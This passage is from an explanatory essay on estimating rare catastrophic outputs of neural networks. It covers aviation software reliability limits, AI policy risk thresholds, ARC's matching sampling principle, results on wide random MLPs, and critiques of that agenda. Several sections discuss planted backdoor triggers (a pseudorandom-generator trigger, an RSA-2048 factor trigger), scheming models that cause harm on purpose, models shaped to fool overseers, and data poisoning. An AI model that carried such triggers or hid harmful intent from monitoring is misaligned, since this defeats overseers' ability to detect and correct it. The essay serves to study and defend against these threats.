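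The published methods differ much as the theory predicts. PROVERO works on networks with millions of units but has an additive gap. NPAQ and its successor can handle very small probabilities, but only in networks with far fewer units. None of these methods has been applied to a large language model.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. The failure probability of a life-critical aircraft system must be no more than about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for a flight of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for that. A system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in ten hours fails once every $10^{10}$ hours on average. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy of the system, or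 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed bugs as they appeared and extrapolated the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued over the remaining eleven orders of magnitude, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

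Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not remove the need for testing. If three separately written programs each fail once in ten thousand cases and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in $10^{12}$ cases. But nobody can confirm independence at that level without the tests that redundancy was supposed to replace. Their objection also applies to estimates from a network's internals. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a harmful output that needs 20 features at once, each active 1% of the time, and multiplies these probabilities to get $10^{-40}$. If an unusual input that activates all 20 features appears once in a million runs, the true probability is about $10^{-6}$.

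Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record should lead someone to believe. Suppose that, before testing, every value of $p$ seems equally likely. After $N$ clean runs, the chance that the next $K$ uses are also clean is

$$\frac{N + 1}{N + K + 1}.$$

A long clean record therefore gives only about an even chance of another equally long one. After 18,400 clean runs, the chance of a billion uses without a failure is about one in 54,000. A more confident starting belief would raise that chance, but most of the confidence would then come from the belief and not from the tests. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds as "relatively modest".

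Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing and one with one input a month needs 16 days. A language model has part of this advantage, since a developer can run many copies at once without waiting for real users. Heavy use removes much of the advantage because it requires so many tests. At one second per run, the 300 billion runs needed to cover one day at a billion uses would take 10,000 processors almost a year. Someone or something must also judge every output, which Butler and Finelli point out can take longer than producing it.

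Engineering standards reflect these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about a program's development, because there was not enough confidence in the available methods. It instead sets strict requirements for how engineers design, review and test the software.

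### Thresholds in AI policy

AI policies usually describe acceptable risk in words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no number for the acceptable probability of such harm. Safeguards must reduce the risk sufficiently, and OpenAI judges whether they do.

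Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to defining measurable risk tiers. The tiers must refer to what a model can do and may also use estimates of risk. Companies must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, in numbers or in words.

The rates that developers publish tend to be large enough to measure by ordinary sampling. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a set of filters against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts and reported that the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. If the attempts are a random sample of some kind of attack, then by Hoeffding's inequality the 4.4% figure is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate for that kind of attack, with 95% confidence. Additive error is the right measure here because nobody claims that successful attacks are extremely rare.

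Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, could connect such measurements to a decision. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues sketch one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A hypothetical developer measures how much effort a red team needs to get past the safeguards, uses a numerical model to estimate how many real attackers would give up, and concludes that the safeguards keep the risk low.

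The amount of testing needed depends on what "low" means. One developer might mean at most one harmful reply per million queries, which 3 million clean runs can support. Another might mean at most a 1% chance of any catastrophic output in a year at a billion uses a day. That requires $p$ to be below $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which would take about 110 trillion clean runs to support.

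## Estimates that promise less than worst-case accuracy

Testing cannot realistically confirm that $p$ is below $3 \times 10^{-14}$, and unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a relative estimate of it for every network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this hardness result and doesn't require its estimates to be accurate for every network. Instead, they should use all the information about when the bad output occurs that was available to the training process or to the model itself.

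ARC aims for a best guess at the probability rather than a proven bound. It does not expect proven bounds to be feasible in general, because they tend to widen with every layer of the network. It expects a best guess to be good enough to expose a model that sometimes causes harm on purpose. Such a model must contain some information, learned in training, about when to cause harm.

### Best guesses about random formulas

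ARC illustrates the idea with 3-CNF formulas. A clause with three different variables fails for one of their eight settings, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If we treat all $C$ clauses as independent, the probability that they all hold is

$$\left(\tfrac78\right)^C.$$

For the three-clause formula used earlier, this gives 343/512, or about 0.67. The true value is 0.625.

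Clauses that share variables are not independent, so the estimate is usually off for a particular formula, but it is exactly right on average over random formulas. If a coin flip decides whether to negate each literal, a fixed assignment fails each clause with probability 1/8, independently of the others, so it satisfies the formula with probability $(7/8)^C$. This holds for every assignment, so $(7/8)^C$ is also the average of $p$ over formulas.

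An estimate can be right on average and still badly wrong for every formula. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the estimate is $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$, but the smallest possible positive value of $p$ is $2^{-100}$, which is about 49,000 times larger. At most one formula in 49,000 is therefore satisfiable. The estimate is at least 49,000 times too low for those formulas, and the true value is 0 for the rest. ARC still considers the estimate reasonable because nobody has a fast way to tell which formulas are satisfiable.

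If a method tracked a genuine probability distribution over a network's internal states, and every state in that distribution came from a real input, the method could not return a positive estimate without proving that a bad input exists. ARC therefore expects good estimates to come from summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, that may not fit any possible distribution exactly.

The guess fails when someone chooses the formula on purpose. If the 600 random clauses contain no negations, setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, and the average of $p$ over such formulas is about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. Multiplying the clause probabilities still gives $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$, which is too low by a factor of more than $10^{25}$.

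One of ARC's refinements corrects this by fixing the number $m$ of true variables, multiplying the clause probabilities for that $m$, and then averaging over $m$. For random formulas without negations, the result is the exact average. Accounting for even a single variable that appears in 20 clauses and is never negated raises the estimate about sevenfold.

In these examples, anyone who knows how the formula came about can make a much better guess. ARC wants to do the same for neural networks. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step, so ARC would start the estimate from what is typical of random weights and update it at each training step, using the same information. ARC argues that this should be feasible because training itself handles all this information in the time available.

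### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned this hope into a more precise conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta$ be the network and detector combined, with weights $\theta$. An explanation $\pi$ is a string of advice about the network's structure, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$. According to a first version of the principle, every network architecture has an estimator $G$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$

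$$\big(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}[M_\theta]\big)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta].$$

The estimator is allowed about as much computing time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. Averaging that many random runs gives an expected squared error of exactly $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta]$, so the estimator has to match the accuracy of sampling for the same computing time.

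The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces its answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose an explanation suggests that the average output is 0, and the estimator then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 on all of them. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because nothing it has found in the network's structure suggests that the other inputs behave like those 100.

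In this first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context $c$ and a random part $x$. The explanation may not depend on $c$, and the bound applies to the average over random contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

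With many possible contexts, the explanation is too short to list an answer for each.

The principle is only that a good explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" variant adds a way to find it, using a second algorithm that follows the training process and builds $\pi$ alongside the weights. This algorithm takes at most a constant factor longer than training. If it took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

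ARC aims only to match sampling because estimators can't do much better on some networks. Suppose only the first 10 of a network's 100 input bits affect its output, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits look like coin flips. An estimator with time for 512 runs can check half the settings and count each of the others as one half. This is only modestly better than sampling, with a quarter of the expected squared error.

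### What the principle implies for rare outputs

If the output is 0 or 1, its variance is $p(1-p)$. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of $p^2$, so it satisfies the bound whenever

$$p^2 \le \varepsilon^2 p(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} \le \varepsilon^2.$$

With a budget of $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, this covers every $p$ up to $1/(N+1)$. An estimator that always returns 0 therefore matches sampling for every output so rare that fewer than one hit is expected in $N$ runs. The table shows what the bound allows with a million runs.

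| True value of p | Largest error allowed | Estimates allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3% of p | 0.00097 to 0.00103 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 32% of p | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 times p | 0 to 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 32 times p | 0 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

For small $p$, the principle allows a relative error of up to about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Reducing this to 50% requires $N = 4/p$ runs, or 4 billion for $p = 10^{-9}$. Sampling needs roughly the same number, so the principle alone gives no better guarantee for rare outputs than sampling does.

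Averaging over contexts doesn't solve this. If one context in a billion makes the bad output likely, the estimator must return a high probability for that context, but the bound doesn't require anyone to find the context or work out how often it occurs.

### Why structure should help

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that the principle covers the worst case, and that trained networks are far from the worst case. An estimator that matches sampling on every network must be able to use whatever structure a network has. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so ARC expects the same estimator to beat sampling on them by a wide margin.

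In its example, the detector fires only if three conditions hold at once, and each condition holds with probability $10^{-6}$. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, $p$ is their product, $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one hit, whereas ARC estimates that about 3 million runs would be enough to estimate the three conditions separately. That is optimistic, since a million runs have a 37% chance of giving no hits for a condition this rare. But checking all three conditions on each of 100 million runs would give the product to within about 17%, and that is still a tiny fraction of $10^{18}$ runs.

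This saving depends on independence, which a simple analysis can wrongly assume. In ARC's example, $(x_1 \land x_2) \land (x_2 \land x_3)$, each bracket holds with probability 1/4, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8 because both brackets contain $x_2$. In a large network, a shared cause may be much harder to find, and missing it can make the estimate far too low, as in the earlier example with 20 features.

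### Results on wide random networks

The best evidence for the principle so far comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. Each weight and each input is drawn independently from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one such network.

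We can calculate the average output of a single ReLU unit without running it. Suppose the unit has two independent standard Gaussian inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the unit's average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99.

Later layers are harder because their units share inputs and the sums are only approximately normal. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants, roughly up to some order $K$, from those of the previous layer until it reaches the output.

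The theorems concern the mean squared error, averaged over random weights. For networks of width $n$ and a fixed number of layers, the best algorithm achieves an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, and the factor-of-$n$ speed-up requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/n$.

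The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. At that width, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they often do worse than sampling when compared by running time because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

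These figures are for additive error in an average output, but Wu and colleagues also tested rare events. They replaced the last layer of ReLU units with units that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability. The algorithm had about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Wu and colleagues grouped the probabilities into tenfold ranges and divided the typical error in each range by the typical probability, so always estimating 0 gives an error of 100%.

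For probabilities of about $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 100 times smaller than $1/5{,}695$, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Random sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that, over a thousand times the budget. The algorithm outperformed every other method down to nearly $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating 0.

One comparison method used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of each final unit's input and assumed a normal distribution. Adding the third cumulant improved the estimates, and computing the cumulants from the weights improved them further. So the algorithm did better partly because it captured some of the skew that determines how heavy a tail is, although the principle itself does not require such accuracy in the tail.

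Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like $(L/n)^K$ for random networks with $L$ hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the networks are very deep, or when they are narrow and the target error is very small. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for better algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

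Trained networks are harder still, and AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls the task for them "remarkably hard". The algorithm works because high-order cumulants are small in wide random networks, but training can make particular ones large. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that an explanation, updated at each training step, could list the ones to track. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling with a mechanistic method on a trained model with only 432 parameters from *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models.

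### A planted trigger

Cryptography provides networks on which even a well-informed guess may fail. A pseudorandom generator $g$ turns a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Most cryptographers believe such generators exist, although this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Suppose $g$ turns $n$ bits into $2n$ bits, and the detector fires when $g(x)$ equals a fixed string $y$.

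If $y$ is random, $p$ is almost certainly 0. There are $2^{2n}$ possible strings, and at most $2^n$ are outputs of the generator, so the chance that some seed produces $y$ is at most $2^{-n}$. But if someone secretly picks a seed $s$ and sets $y = g(s)$, then $s$ triggers the detector, so $p$ is at least $2^{-n}$.

A relative guarantee would require an estimate of 0 in almost every random case and a positive estimate in every planted one. An efficient estimator that achieved this would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which is impossible by assumption. A pseudorandom generator lets anyone produce hard networks in large numbers, while the SAT argument shows only that they exist.

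By ARC's standard, a good estimate of $p$ depends on how $y$ was chosen. For a random $y$, the average of $p$ is $2^{-2n}$, because each seed produces $y$ with that probability. For a planted $y$ that only one seed produces, $p$ is $2^{-n}$. If $y$ is equally likely to be random or planted, the average is about $2^{-(n+1)}$. That estimate is half the true value if $y$ was planted. If $y$ is random and no seed produces it, $p$ is 0 and the estimate's relative error is infinite.

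Whoever planted $y$ knows $s$, and a single run on $s$ proves that $p$ is positive. Hilton accepts that an estimator may need advice pointing out a hidden trigger like this one. In the train-and-explain version, if training used $s$, an algorithm that follows training could include it in the explanation. The opposite advice, that $y$ is random, can't be checked this way. The Alignment Research Center is willing to rely on unverifiable advice, as long as it comes from an algorithm that followed the training process.

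This makes access to training essential. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which one the rewritten code came from. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone disguised a network's weights this way, and gives this as a reason to monitor training. An outside auditor who receives only the weights might therefore lack the information the method needs.

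Even a complete record of training may not be enough. If an outsider slips $y$ into the training data and keeps $s$ secret, the record contains $y$ but not $s$. An estimate that uses everything available to the training process could still be unable to distinguish a planted trigger from a random string.

### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has yet found. A model could behave well until its input contains one of these primes, which it can check by dividing RSA-2048 by the number in the input. Neither the model nor the training data contains this trigger.

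Anyone who finds the check inside this network can easily estimate $p$. If the input is 1,024 random bits, two of the $2^{1024}$ possible inputs are prime factors of RSA-2048, so $p = 2^{-1023}$, or about $10^{-308}$. This value has no relative error, but it is of little use because it is far too small to influence training and does not indicate how often the factors will appear in real inputs once someone has found them.

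The Alignment Research Center wants to be able to train such behaviour out of a model without factoring the number, so it wants to allow input distributions that nobody can sample from, such as texts that contain a factor of RSA-2048. The model is certain to produce the bad output under that distribution. An estimator that worked from a description of the distribution could deduce this by matching the condition in the description with the check in the network. Hilton makes a similar suggestion for inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros.

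Describing a distribution this way amounts to conditioning on a rare event, so no fast method can handle every such description unless P = NP. This description is easy to handle because it contains the same test as the network. But someone, or some search procedure, must still propose RSA-2048 as a condition.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, criticises the approach in a 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He points out that an astronomically small estimate, as in the RSA-2048 case, would be lost in the noise of training, and says that ARC has proposed no solution. He also doubts the standard itself, because he cannot find a clear meaning for the requirement that an estimate reflect all the information in the model.

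On one reading, the estimate should include every regularity that the training algorithm built into the weights. Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what this implies in a concrete case. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular threat. A reply could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he does not see how to add up their probabilities.

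On another reading, the developer should extract a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its opportunity to strike is. Matolcsi agrees this would be valuable, but the estimate would be a belief the model holds while planning, and he does not see how following probability distributions through the network would reveal it.

In a later comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that most of Matolcsi's questions had much clearer answers in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting ones. The matching sampling principle makes the standard more concrete, since anyone can measure whether an estimator matches sampling. But for very rare outputs, an estimate of zero already meets that standard, so the principle does not establish what makes an estimate of a tiny probability good.

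Matolcsi next objects that an estimate can miss correlations that exist in the world and not in the network. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Treating the properties as independent gives a probability of $8 \times 10^{-12}$ that all three occur together. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones. If all three occurred together once in 100,000 prompts, the estimate would be more than a million times too low, and a sample of 10,000 would still contain no such prompt about 90% of the time.

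According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimator should find the correlation if the model's weights represent it, and otherwise need not do better than the model. He finds this standard reasonable for a model that plans to cause harm, but he thinks it makes estimates of accidental failures nearly useless, because the model usually has no information about how often such failures will happen.

The Alignment Research Center now accepts sampling as a way to learn about the world, and reserves mechanistic analysis for the model. Training may have shaped a model to look good to its overseers, or even to fool them, but nothing has shaped ordinary data that way unless someone has poisoned it. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output from its weights.

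This works well when the form of the distribution is known. For rare combinations of properties, the samples provide little information about the tail, so the estimate depends on the form the researcher assumes. Parulekar and Liu's worst underestimates appear to have come mainly from assumed forms that did not fit the tail. ARC says it has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem.

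Matolcsi's last objection is that the results were weak. When he wrote, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods had lost to importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and its main theoretical result concerned a toy setting. ARC replies that his posts came out before much of what is now central to its research. The work on random networks partly answers the objection, because it clearly beats sampling, including on probabilities of around one in a million. The objection has not yet been answered for trained models. ARC says that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

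Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, estimates its chances of success in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
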